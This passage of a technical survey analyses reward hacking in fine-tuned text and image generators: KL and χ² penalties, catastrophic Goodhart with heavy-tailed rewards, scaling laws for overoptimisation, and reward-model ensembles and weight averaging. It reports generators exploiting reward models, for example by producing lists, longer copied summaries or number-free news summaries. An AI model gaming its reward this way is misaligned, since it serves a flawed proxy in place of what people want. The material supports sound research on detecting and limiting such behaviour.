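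An ensemble can therefore allow more improvement at the same risk if its members make different mistakes. Developers can also use up the whole gain by weakening the penalty. With one flawed model in five, cutting β from 1 to 0.2 brings the flawed image's probability back to 13%. If all five models overrate the image, only the penalty limits its probability.

### Computing the penalty for a diffusion model

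The KL figures above compare the probabilities of finished images. A diffusion model can reach the same image along countless denoising paths, and the image's probability is an integral over all of them, which has no known formula. Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, avoid the integral with a bound that needs only the individual steps:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_0 \mid c)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(x_0 \mid c)\big) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{x_t \sim p_\theta}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t,c)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1} \mid x_t,c)\big)\Big].$$

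The proof first compares whole paths instead of finished images. Throwing away the intermediate images can only make two generators harder to tell apart, so the divergence between finished images is at most the divergence between paths. Since the log-probability of a path is a sum over its steps, the divergence between paths splits into the sum on the right. The starting noise adds nothing to this sum because both generators draw it from the same distribution.

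Fan and colleagues keep the amount of noise in each step fixed, so the divergence of a step has the squared-distance form given in the first section. Since the centre of each Gaussian is a linear function of the noise that the network predicts, the divergence also equals

$$w_t\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c) - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t,c)\big\|^2,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the predicted noise and the weight $w_t$ depends only on the noise schedule. In practice, developers run both networks on the same noisy image and compare their predictions. The noisy images come from the trained generator, so the reference network may face inputs far from its own training data, where its predictions are less reliable.

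A small sum guarantees a small divergence between finished images, so the bound is conservative. The sum exceeds that divergence by the divergence between the paths that the generators take to the same finished image. The penalty therefore applies to a generator that changes its path even when the finished image stays the same.

Real training runs only approximate this penalty. Changing the generator's weights alters both its prediction for each noisy image and which noisy images it produces later. Fan and colleagues left the second effect out of the gradient to save computation, and found that using the first alone worked well. Developers of language models also approximate the penalty, by estimating the KL divergence from samples and clipping the estimate. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) bounds the resulting error separately from the errors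 due to limited samples and to the reward model.

### Errors with heavy tails

The worst error in the worked example was 5 points, but a real reward model might make far larger errors on far rarer outputs. Raising an output's probability from a tiny $q$ to $\alpha$ increases the divergence from the reference model by about $\alpha \log(\alpha/q)$ nats and increases the expected reward by $\alpha$ times the output's excess reward. If the excess grows faster than $\log(1/q)$ as outputs get rarer, the penalty eventually stops deterring the model from producing them.

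Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, turn this into a theorem about heavy-tailed rewards, meaning those for which the probability of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-at}$. Their construction picks a high threshold $t$ and raises the probability of exceeding it to $c/t$, for some constant $c$. The outputs above the threshold score at least $t$, so the average reward rises by roughly $c$ or more. The cost is at most about

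$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{P(X>t)}$$

nats, where $X$ is the reward of an output from the reference model. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the cost goes to zero as the threshold rises.

The table gives figures for $c = 10$ and two possible tails. The probability of exceeding $t$ is $t^{-3}$ for the heavy tail and $e^{-t}$ for the light one.

| Threshold | Heavy tail: gain in proxy reward | Heavy tail: KL (nats) | Light tail: gain in proxy reward | Light tail: KL (nats) |
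|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15 | 0.15 | 10 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 15 | 0.0003 | 10 | 10.0 |

Since $c$ can be any number, a generator can earn arbitrarily high proxy reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If the true reward has a light tail, as any bounded reward does, its average approaches the reference model's as the KL divergence approaches zero. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure ceases to be a good one when it becomes a target. This part of their argument requires no assumption about how errors relate to quality.

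The theorem proves that such generators exist but doesn't show that training finds them. With a heavy-tailed reward, the normalising total $Z$ in the reweighting formula is infinite at every β, so the penalised objective has no maximum for training to approach. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that proxy reward and KL divergence would both keep growing, in which case the true reward might grow too. They are more worried about runs that hold the KL divergence at a fixed target. In such runs, a generator can raise its proxy reward by making its rare hacked outputs more extreme, and it can offset the added divergence by giving up quality in its ordinary outputs.

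Light-tailed errors are much less dangerous if they are also independent of the true reward. Write the proxy as $r^* + \varepsilon$, so that the ideal generator is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\; e^{r^*(x)/\beta}\; e^{\varepsilon(x)/\beta}.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is independent of $r^*$, the last factor has the same average at every level of true reward, so it does not affect the distribution of true reward. The generator then gets as much true reward as it would if trained on $r^*$ itself at the same β, and the error only adds to the KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that, as a result, average true reward grows without limit as β approaches zero if true reward has no upper limit. This requires the averages to be finite, which they are at every β for normally distributed errors, but only at β above 1 for the light tail in the table.

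Heavy-tailed and light-tailed errors also lead to different results without a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues consider keeping only the outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If the errors are independent of the true reward, then as the threshold rises, the average true reward of the kept outputs approaches its value without filtering when the errors' tail is heavy enough, but grows without limit when the tail is light enough.

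### The tails of real reward models

To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open language reward models, a Pythia-based model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed, for Pythia on random tokens and for Starling on the Llama text. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

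Random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched directly for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but its log-probability under the Llama model was about −1,340. A generator that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the Llama model and gain only about 0.02 points of average reward. The result is evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in this reward model, but the search covered a small part of more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences, and light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors without proving them.

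The reassuring theorem also assumes that the reward model's errors are independent of true quality, which Kwa and colleagues doubt holds in practice. Earlier experiments on text had found that true reward falls after enough optimisation, which should not happen if errors are light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues favour the explanation that errors are related to quality, because outputs that exploit a reward model's errors may tend to have features that people dislike. In the worked example, the overrated image is also a bad one.

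Independence can't be replaced by the weaker condition that the proxy's error averages zero at every level of true reward. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the true reward is normally distributed, and the error varies widely when the true reward is between −1 and 1 but is zero everywhere else. The very highest proxy scores then come almost entirely from outputs with true reward in that range, so stricter selection can't push the average true reward beyond 1.

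### Rewards with a limited range

Some image rewards have a fixed range, such as the fraction of requested objects that a detector finds in a picture, which is always between 0 and 1. Such a reward cannot be heavy-tailed, so catastrophic Goodhart in the strict sense is impossible. A standard inequality shows that if the scores span a range $R$, a generator can raise their average by at most $R\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, where KL is its divergence from the reference model. With a range of 1 and a divergence of 0.01 nats, the gain is at most about 0.07.

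Strictly, no reward on digital images or texts of limited length is heavy-tailed, because there are finitely many possible images or texts, so the reward has a maximum. Kwa and colleagues therefore treat a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its range. A reward model whose last layer can output any number might qualify. Their measurements cover only language, so they do not show whether image reward models have such tails.

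A limited range does not prevent ordinary reward hacking. The flawed image made up over 96% of the output with an excess of only 5 points.

GRPO divides each reward by the spread of scores within its group. This limits the influence of extreme scores, so in a group of 16 images, a single outlier gets an advantage of at most 3.9, however high its score. But dividing the reward by a spread $s$ while leaving the penalty alone also has roughly the same effect as multiplying β by $s$. For the four images in the first section with scores from 0.502 to 0.508, the spread is about 0.002, so the penalty has about 1/450 of its nominal strength relative to the raw reward, and even a reward with a very narrow range can overwhelm it.

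Developers can also clip an unbounded reward, though Kwa and colleagues warn that clipping can introduce errors. A stock-trading agent with clipped rewards, for instance, would receive the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

### A penalty that grows faster on rare outputs

The KL divergence is lenient toward rare outputs because it averages the logarithm of the probability ratio. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence averages the ratio itself:

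$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right] - 1.$$

In the heavy-tailed example, raising the threshold from 1,000 to 1,000,000 cut the KL divergence from 0.15 to 0.0003 nats. The χ² divergence rises from about 100,000 to about 100 million. More generally, for any quantity $f$ with a finite variance on the reference model's outputs, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

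$$\big|\mathbb{E}_\pi[f] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[f]\big| \;\le\; \mathrm{sd}_{\text{ref}}(f)\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

If $f$ is the reward model's error, a limit on the χ² divergence from the reference model also limits how much of the proxy reward can come from error, even if the error has a heavy tail.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, develop this reply to catastrophic Goodhart with Rényi divergences. These have an adjustable order, with the KL divergence as the limit at order 1 and $\log(1+\chi^2)$ at order 2. They prove that a Rényi penalty keeps the reward finite for a class of heavy tails that includes $e^{-\sqrt t}$, where a KL penalty can fail. In their simulations, higher orders also reduced inflation of the proxy reward and kept it closer to the true reward.

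Changing the penalty at each denoising step cannot give diffusion models this protection. For two Gaussians with the same covariance, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is twice the KL divergence, so replacing KL with Rényi at each step only doubles β. Stronger protection requires the probability ratio of the whole path. That ratio is a product over all the steps, and its average is hard to estimate because a few extreme paths can dominate it.

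### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

The definition of reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues starts from a proxy that correlates with the true reward on the reference model's own outputs. Call this correlation $\kappa$. The definition allows any relation between the two rewards on outputs that the reference model never produces, so a guarantee has to limit how far the generator moves toward them. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

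$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[r^*] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[r^*]}{\sigma^*} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\kappa}\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde r] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[\tilde r]}{\tilde\sigma} - \sqrt{(1-\kappa^2)\,\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}\right),$$

where $\sigma^*$ and $\tilde\sigma$ are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards on the reference model's outputs.

To prove this, we rescale both rewards to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on those outputs and call the results $z^*$ and $\tilde z$. The difference $\tilde z - \kappa z^*$ then has mean 0 and variance $1-\kappa^2$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, its average under the trained generator is at most $\sqrt{(1-\kappa^2)\chi^2}$, and rearranging gives the result.

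If the right-hand side is positive, the generator has truly improved. To make it as large as possible, developers would maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde r] - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}, \qquad \lambda = \tilde\sigma\sqrt{1-\kappa^2}.$$

The bound can be informative. In the previous section's example, where the reference model produced 90% ordinary images, 9% good ones and 1% flawed ones, and the proxy misjudged only the flawed ones, $\kappa$ is 0.58. The table applies the bound to the generators trained with a KL penalty.

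| β | Change in average proxy reward | Lower bound on change in true reward | Actual change in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.21 | +0.05 | +0.06 |
| 0.5 | +0.72 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| 0.25 | +1.70 | −0.95 | −0.78 |

Someone who knew $\kappa$ could conclude that β = 1 is safe without measuring the trained generator's true reward at all.

The formula also shows that an ensemble reduces the penalty needed. Averaging five reward models, only one of which has the flaw, raises $\kappa$ from 0.58 to 0.98. The average has a fifth of the error, so the required $\lambda$ also falls to a fifth, from 0.28 to 0.056.

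Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, sharpen the bound. They ask how badly a generator could do under any true reward that has correlation $\kappa$ with the proxy, and find that the worst possible change, in standard deviations of the true reward, is

$$\kappa\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde z] - \sqrt{1-\kappa^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde z]^2}.$$

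No better guarantee is possible from the correlation alone. In the three-image example, the guarantee equals the actual change at every β because the true reward is the least favourable one that fits the correlation.

Both bounds have limits. They require the reference model to give some probability to everything the trained generator produces, so they can't certify an improvement that depends on outputs the reference model would never produce. Laidlaw and colleagues also show that for any $\kappa$ between 0 and 1 there are cases in which a better policy exists but their bound never rises above zero, so maximising it is safe but achieves nothing. The value of $\kappa$ is also usually unknown. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the penalty strength by looking at the true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng point out that developers can't do this in practice, and instead pick the $\kappa$ whose trained policy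 has the best worst-case result, but they concede that there is no principled way to choose it.

### Penalising where a policy ends up

For systems that act over many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues apply the χ² penalty to the states a policy visits as well as the actions it takes, because small changes in its actions can add up. In a diabetes treatment simulator, the proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy can stay close to the reference policy's actions, giving slightly less insulin at each step, and still move the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

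A policy can choose actions with nearly the same probabilities as a reference policy and still spend its time in very different states. Suppose the reference policy leaves a good state for a permanently bad one with probability 1% per step, and a new policy does so with probability 2%. The KL divergence between their action distributions in the good state is only 0.004 nats per step. But if future steps are discounted by 1% each, the discounted share of time spent in the good state falls from a half to a third. If the proxy reward favours the bad state, a penalty on actions may not prevent this change. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that such a case exists for any penalty based on a broad class of divergences between action distributions, including KL and χ².

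The distinction disappears for a chatbot that gives one response to each prompt, because the response is the only action. It matters less for diffusion models because the DPOK bound adds up the divergences of all the denoising steps. If the total is small, the distribution of finished images must be close to the reference model's.

Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments fit the theory for systems that act in an environment. In the diabetes simulator, the best penalties on actions left the true reward slightly below the reference policy's −72,600, while a χ² penalty on states and actions raised it to −47,600. Without a penalty, it fell to −599,000. The choice of divergence mattered much less for text, where a larger reward model stood in for the true reward. The reference model scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16. The best KL penalty reached 16.81 and the best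 χ² penalty 16.94, a difference smaller than the variation between random seeds with KL.

Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to estimate how much more often the new policy visits each state than the reference policy does, so that they can apply the penalty to states. Liu, Sun and Zheng found that this network was trained too little, which let the policy reach states that the reference policy never visits. More training reduced such visits and improved worst-case results. They also tested a reward-model ensemble on text. The ensemble alone improved only slightly on the reference model, and its worst-case result was lower than that of their method, though their method optimises worst-case performance. They suggest using an ensemble to build a better proxy and then applying the penalty to it.

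### Preference training with a χ² penalty

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) arrive at the χ² divergence by studying a different problem, the shortage of data, in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. They assume that the human comparisons cover outputs drawn from the reference model. If a reward model's root-mean-square error on those outputs is $e$, its average error on a new generator's outputs is at most about $e\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$. The χ² divergence therefore measures how well the reward model's accuracy holds on the new generator's outputs, which the KL divergence does not.

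Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO, which trains a generator directly on comparisons. Its penalty is the sum of a χ² term and a KL term. Write $z$ for the ratio between an output's new probability and its probability under the reference model. The best generator then satisfies, up to a constant for each prompt,

$$r(x) = \beta\,(z + \log z), \qquad \text{instead of} \qquad r(x) = \beta \log z$$

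for KL alone. For high-scoring outputs, the ratio now grows roughly in proportion to the reward instead of exponentially. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, it can reach only about $1 + R/\beta$, compared with $e^{R/\beta}$ for KL.

For the flawed image at the start of this section, the combined penalty keeps the share at 0.4% with β = 1 and 0.9% with β = 0.5, where KL alone allowed 13% and 96%. This comparison is a little unfair, because at the same β the combined penalty also holds back good images more. If developers instead tune each penalty so that a good image, worth one extra point, rises from 9% of the output to 21%, they need β = 1 with KL and β ≈ 0.4 with the combined penalty. The flawed image's share is then 13% with KL and 1.1% with the combined penalty. The combined penalty does better because the flawed image is rare, so it would limit an equally rare excellent image in the same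 way.

Huang and colleagues construct a case in which DPO performs poorly for every choice of β. A safe response has probability one half and a true reward of one half. Two other responses, one excellent and one worthless, are so rare that the data may well include neither, and the reward model may score the worthless one as if it were the excellent one. With a small β, DPO puts too much probability on the worthless response, and with a large β it stays too close to the reference model to match the safe response's reward. With a suitable β, χPO's shortfall in reward relative to the safe response shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons.

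In the general case, χPO is likewise guaranteed to do nearly as well as any generator whose outputs the data cover well. However, the constant in the guarantee grows as $e^{2R}$, where $R$ is the reward range, and this factor is about 22,000 when $R = 5$. Huang and colleagues attribute the factor to the Bradley-Terry model and note that all earlier results of this kind contain it. The proof also assumes that annotators choose according to the true reward, apart from random noise, so the guarantee does not cover biases they share.

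## Experiments on text models

The cleanest tests of both defences use text models. Language models come in a wide range of sizes, so researchers can train dozens of small reward models and use a much larger one, the gold model, in place of the true reward. They can also compute the exact probability of any text a generator produces, which makes the KL divergence from the reference model easy to estimate by sampling. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$ nats, and most papers treat this figure as exact. By this formula, picking the best of 1,000 responses gives a divergence of 5.9 nats, and picking the best of 60,000 gives 10.

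### The rise and fall of the true reward

Later experiments followed the design that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project as the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the pairs. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter generator against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, a reinforcement learning method that limits how much each update changes the generator. Most runs had no reference penalty.

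The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on rising. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ as the distance from the reference model, two simple curves fit the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $a$ determines how fast the score rises and $b$ how soon it starts to fall. For best-of-n, the derivative is zero at $d = a/(2b)$, where the score peaks. The score falls back to its starting value at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. For reinforcement learning, it does so at $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the KL divergence at the peak.

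Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for $n$ up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less well supported. Its slope is infinite at $d = 0$, so it can't be right for very small $d$.

The square root follows if the reference model's outputs have normally distributed rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$. Reweighting the outputs by $e^{r/\beta}$ then raises the mean reward by $m = \sigma^2/\beta$ and leaves the standard deviation unchanged. The KL divergence from the reference model is $m^2/2\sigma^2$ nats, so the gain is $m = \sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. Doubling the gain therefore takes four times the divergence, even with a perfect reward model.

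Larger proxies did better, mainly because $b$ decreased smoothly as the number of parameters grew. Training on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did barely better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons raised the gold score substantially, but repeating the same comparisons four times made no difference compared with using them once.

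A 6-billion-parameter generator started from a higher gold score than the smaller generator and gained less from training. However, its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same.

Gao and colleagues found that, at a given KL divergence, a reference penalty raised the proxy score but made no measurable difference to the gold score. Runs with different penalties all followed the same curve of gold score against divergence, and a stronger penalty just made a run settle at an earlier point on it. They compare this to early stopping. They tested the penalty with only one size of generator and one size of reward model, and they warn that the result may be sensitive to the training settings. Later image experiments also found that the penalty mainly slows reward hacking.

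If the result holds more generally, the penalty can keep a generator from going past the peak but can't raise the peak. Developers would still have to choose β without a gold score, since there isn't one in practice.

Gao and colleagues also caution against using KL divergence to compare different methods. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold score and to lower it. When they compared the two methods at equal proxy scores, the gold-score curves were much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

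The same curve later appeared in DPO and related methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold model and found that the reinforcement learning formula fit win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve. Overoptimization can therefore occur even without a separate reward model. Longer answers are well known to earn undeserved reward, but correcting for length didn't remove the decline and may have made it worse.

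### How much departure the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They prove that, with $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

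where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward and $p$ is the chance that a given response is relevant to a given prompt.

The first term in the minimum is the square-root limit derived above. The second follows because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt, and the best of $N$ normally distributed rewards exceeds the average by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$. Once $K$ reaches about $\log(pM)$, moving further from the reference model can't increase the true reward. Ten times as much data raises this threshold by only 2.3 nats.

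The proof assumes that the quality of each response is independent of every other's, so comparing some responses gives no information about the rest. Real reward models are useful because they generalise to responses that nobody compared, so the result needs to be checked experimentally. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. They then scored 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached.

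For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, against 80.3% for $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for $M$. But a line in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and tests couldn't distinguish it from the $\sqrt{\log M}$ line for that proxy, though they could for the larger proxies with noiseless labels. Returns to data clearly diminish very fast, but the exact form is less certain. The experiments reselected or reweighted fixed samples from the reference model, so they don't show whether the rule holds for a generator that changes during training.

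### Ensembles of fine-tuned copies

Coste and colleagues used this design in 2023 to test ensembles. They usually combined five reward models, all fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, and compared the mean with their two conservative rules, the minimum and the variance penalty. Their generator had 1.4 billion parameters, and most of their results come from reward models with 44 million.

In the best-of-n tests, which went up to 12,500 responses per prompt, all three rules beat single reward models. At the end of the search, their gold scores were up to about 30% higher with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Part of this lead comes from the single model's decline in cases where its gold score peaked earlier in the search. Neither conservative rule showed any overoptimisation, but the mean did when the labels were noisy.

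The ensembles were less effective under reinforcement learning. Without a reference penalty, the conservative rules reduced overoptimisation but didn't stop it. With a small penalty of β = 0.01, they prevented it over 3,000 training steps without notably lowering the gold score. With noisy labels, a single reward model needed β = 0.2 to prevent overoptimisation, which also limited real improvement. The best setting for the mean with noisy labels was β = 0.1.

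This is the best evidence from text that the two defences work well together. In the previous section's worked examples, an ensemble whose members make different mistakes can work with a weaker penalty, and here the conservative rules worked with a penalty twenty times weaker. But if Gao and colleagues are right that a penalty acts like early stopping, some of the success may come from runs that settled before reaching the decline.

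Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the ensemble members disagreed. With noisy labels, the variance among their scores grew about 2.5-fold when the generator trained on the mean, but only about 20% when it trained on the variance-penalised score. So a generator trained on the mean drifts toward outputs on which the members disagree, and the variance penalty largely prevents this. Four members did noticeably better than three, but a fifth added little. The results weren't very sensitive to the weight on the variance.

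The benefit remained when the reward models were larger or had more training data. Even reward models with 1.3 billion parameters, almost as many as the generator, gave better results when combined under the conservative rules than when used alone.

### Twenty-five reward models for each task

Eisenstein and colleagues examined how much the members of an ensemble differ. The 25 reward models mentioned in the first section came from five pretraining runs of the language model T5. They trained such a set for each task at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The pretraining seed determined the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text.

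The three tasks were summarising Reddit posts, continuing a conversation as a helpful assistant, and summarising news articles without introducing factual errors. The first two used comparisons made by people. For the third, the reward came from a model trained to judge whether one text supports another.

Accuracy on familiar data was nearly equal within each group for every task and size, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. Average accuracy ranged from 65.8% to 71.4% on Reddit summaries, depending on size, and from 66.7% to 69.2% on assistant replies.

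The differences appeared when the reward models were used to select summaries. The 3-billion-parameter models gave an average Reddit summary a score of 0.67. When one of them selected the best of 64 summaries, it scored its selection at 2.88. Models from the same pretraining run scored that summary at 2.63, and models from other runs scored it at 2.35. About a tenth of the apparent gain therefore disappears when a model with a different fine-tuning seed scores the summary, and about a quarter disappears when the pretraining seed is different. Two models selected the same summary 43% of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 26% of the time if they didn't.

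This suggests that an ensemble should draw its members from different pretraining runs. Eisenstein and colleagues compared five-member ensembles of this kind (pretraining ensembles) with five-member ensembles whose members share one pretraining run (fine-tuning ensembles). They took 64 summaries from the generator and chose the one with the highest mean score from the 3-billion-parameter reward models. A larger T5 reward model, with an accuracy of 79.5% on Reddit summaries, then judged the chosen summaries against the generator's ordinary ones. The chosen summaries won 90.0% of the time with a pretraining ensemble, 87.3% with a fine-tuning ensemble and 85.3% with a single model. For assistant replies, with 32 candidates, the figures were 81.6%, 80.5% and 77.9%.

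The combining rule mattered less. For Reddit summaries with the largest pretraining ensembles, win rates ranged from 88.3% with the minimum to 90.0% with the mean. The conservative rules did slightly better only with smaller reward models, where individual errors are presumably larger.

Reinforcement learning was a harder test. The table shows the judge's average score for Reddit summaries after training with the ensemble's mean reward and different strengths of the reference penalty.

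| β | Single model, 220M | Fine-tuning ensemble, 220M | Pretraining ensemble, 220M | Single model, 770M | Fine-tuning ensemble, 770M | Pretraining ensemble, 770M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.78 | −0.79 | −0.78 | −0.39 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| 0.1 | −0.40 | −0.39 | −0.37 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| 0.03 | −0.46 | −0.46 | −0.34 | 1.51 | 1.66 | 1.85 |
| 0.01 | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |

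At β = 0.3, the choice of training reward hardly matters because the penalty keeps the generator close to the reference model. As the penalty weakens, the ensembles do better than the single reward model. With 770-million-parameter models, the pretraining ensemble still improves at β = 0.01, where the other two have started to get worse. With the smallest models, all three get worse, though the pretraining ensemble declines less. A single 770-million-parameter reward model beats every ensemble of five 220-million-parameter models at each of these settings.

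Eisenstein and colleagues used a second judge, the language model PaLM 2, to compare outputs from the runs with the largest reward models. It also rated the ensembles' outputs above those of single models, but its ratings revealed more reward hacking. Win rates fell at high KL divergence in runs where the first judge's ratings had shown less of it.

### The hacks that survived

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked at the outputs themselves and found several habits that the pretraining ensembles had failed to prevent.

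After training on the ensemble, about half of the generator's assistant replies were lists. In the human comparisons, about 8% of replies were lists, with no clear difference between preferred and rejected ones. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. News summaries became short and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid factual errors. Ensembles brought only small improvements on the news task.

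Some of this comes from the data. People slightly preferred Reddit summaries that were longer or copied more, and training amplified these preferences far beyond anything in the comparisons. The lists are harder to explain, since people showed no preference for them. The pretraining runs shared an architecture and a source of text, so the ensemble members may have had a common tendency from the start, but the experiment doesn't show whether they did.

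In either case, the ensemble members share these errors, so averaging does not remove them, according to the theorem on ensemble means. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier findings that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for borderline cases but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

### Why the two studies disagree

Coste and colleagues concluded that conservative ensembles practically eliminate overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling, and also in reinforcement learning when combined with a small penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. The type of ensemble can't explain the difference, because Coste and colleagues used fine-tuning ensembles, the weaker kind. The size of the reward models can't explain it either, because most of the results from Coste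 and colleagues come from models smaller than any that Eisenstein and colleagues trained.

The labels are a more likely explanation. In the synthetic setup, one gold model supplies the labels and later grades the results, and the only noise comes from flipping labels at random. These flips can make a reward model less accurate, but they don't systematically favour long answers or lists, as human annotators may.

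The studies also differ in how far they pushed the generator. Coste and colleagues trained for 3,000 steps in most runs and read off the KL divergence and gold score along the way. Eisenstein and colleagues trained for 20,000 steps at each penalty strength, roughly to convergence. They object that, partway through a run, the generator may not yet have found the highest reward available at its current divergence. (Step counts from two different setups aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is large.)

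Finally, a gold model that overrated lists, as the proxies did, would not detect that hack, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues found the hacks that remained with ensembles by counting features of the text.

Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear how much each contributes. But the results are compatible, because ensembles seem to work well against errors that vary from seed to seed, which make up much of the error in a synthetic setup, and poorly against errors that come from people or pretraining.

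### Cheaper substitutes

An ensemble of four reward models has to score every output four times. In tests by Fu and Xue (2026) in *UMM-RM*, using models with 1.1 billion parameters, the ensemble took 1,544 milliseconds per batch, compared with 382 for a single model. Training took four hours instead of one. Researchers have tried several ways to get the benefit of an ensemble with less computation.

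**Averaging the weights.** Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, fine-tune several reward models and average their weights into one network, which then costs no more to run than a single model. It isn't obvious that this should work, because a neural network's score isn't a linear function of its weights. But if the members' weights $\phi_i$ lie close to their average $\bar\phi$, a Taylor expansion gives

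$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^M r_{\phi_i}(x) \;\approx\; r_{\bar\phi}(x) + \frac{1}{2M}\sum_{i=1}^M (\phi_i - \bar\phi)^{\top} H(x)\,(\phi_i - \bar\phi),$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the score with respect to the weights. The first-order terms cancel, so the averaged network scores an output almost as the ensemble would, as long as the members haven't moved far apart.

In practice, WARM's reward models must share a pretraining run. Ramé and colleagues found that averaging the weights of two such models gave a network at least as accurate as the two were on average, and they note that this fails for networks trained from scratch. WARM therefore can't use the diversity between pretraining runs that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. Its members instead differ in data order, learning rate and dropout rate, and can start from different checkpoints of an earlier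 fine-tuning run.

On summarisation, a generator trained with WARM beat one trained with a single reward model 79.4% of the time, according to an automatic preference judge. The judge's score still rose and then fell during training, but averaging six or ten reward models instead of two raised the score and delayed the fall. Ramé and colleagues argue that weight averaging handles wrong labels better than an ordinary ensemble does, because each run memorises them differently and averaging the weights keeps mainly what the runs have in common.

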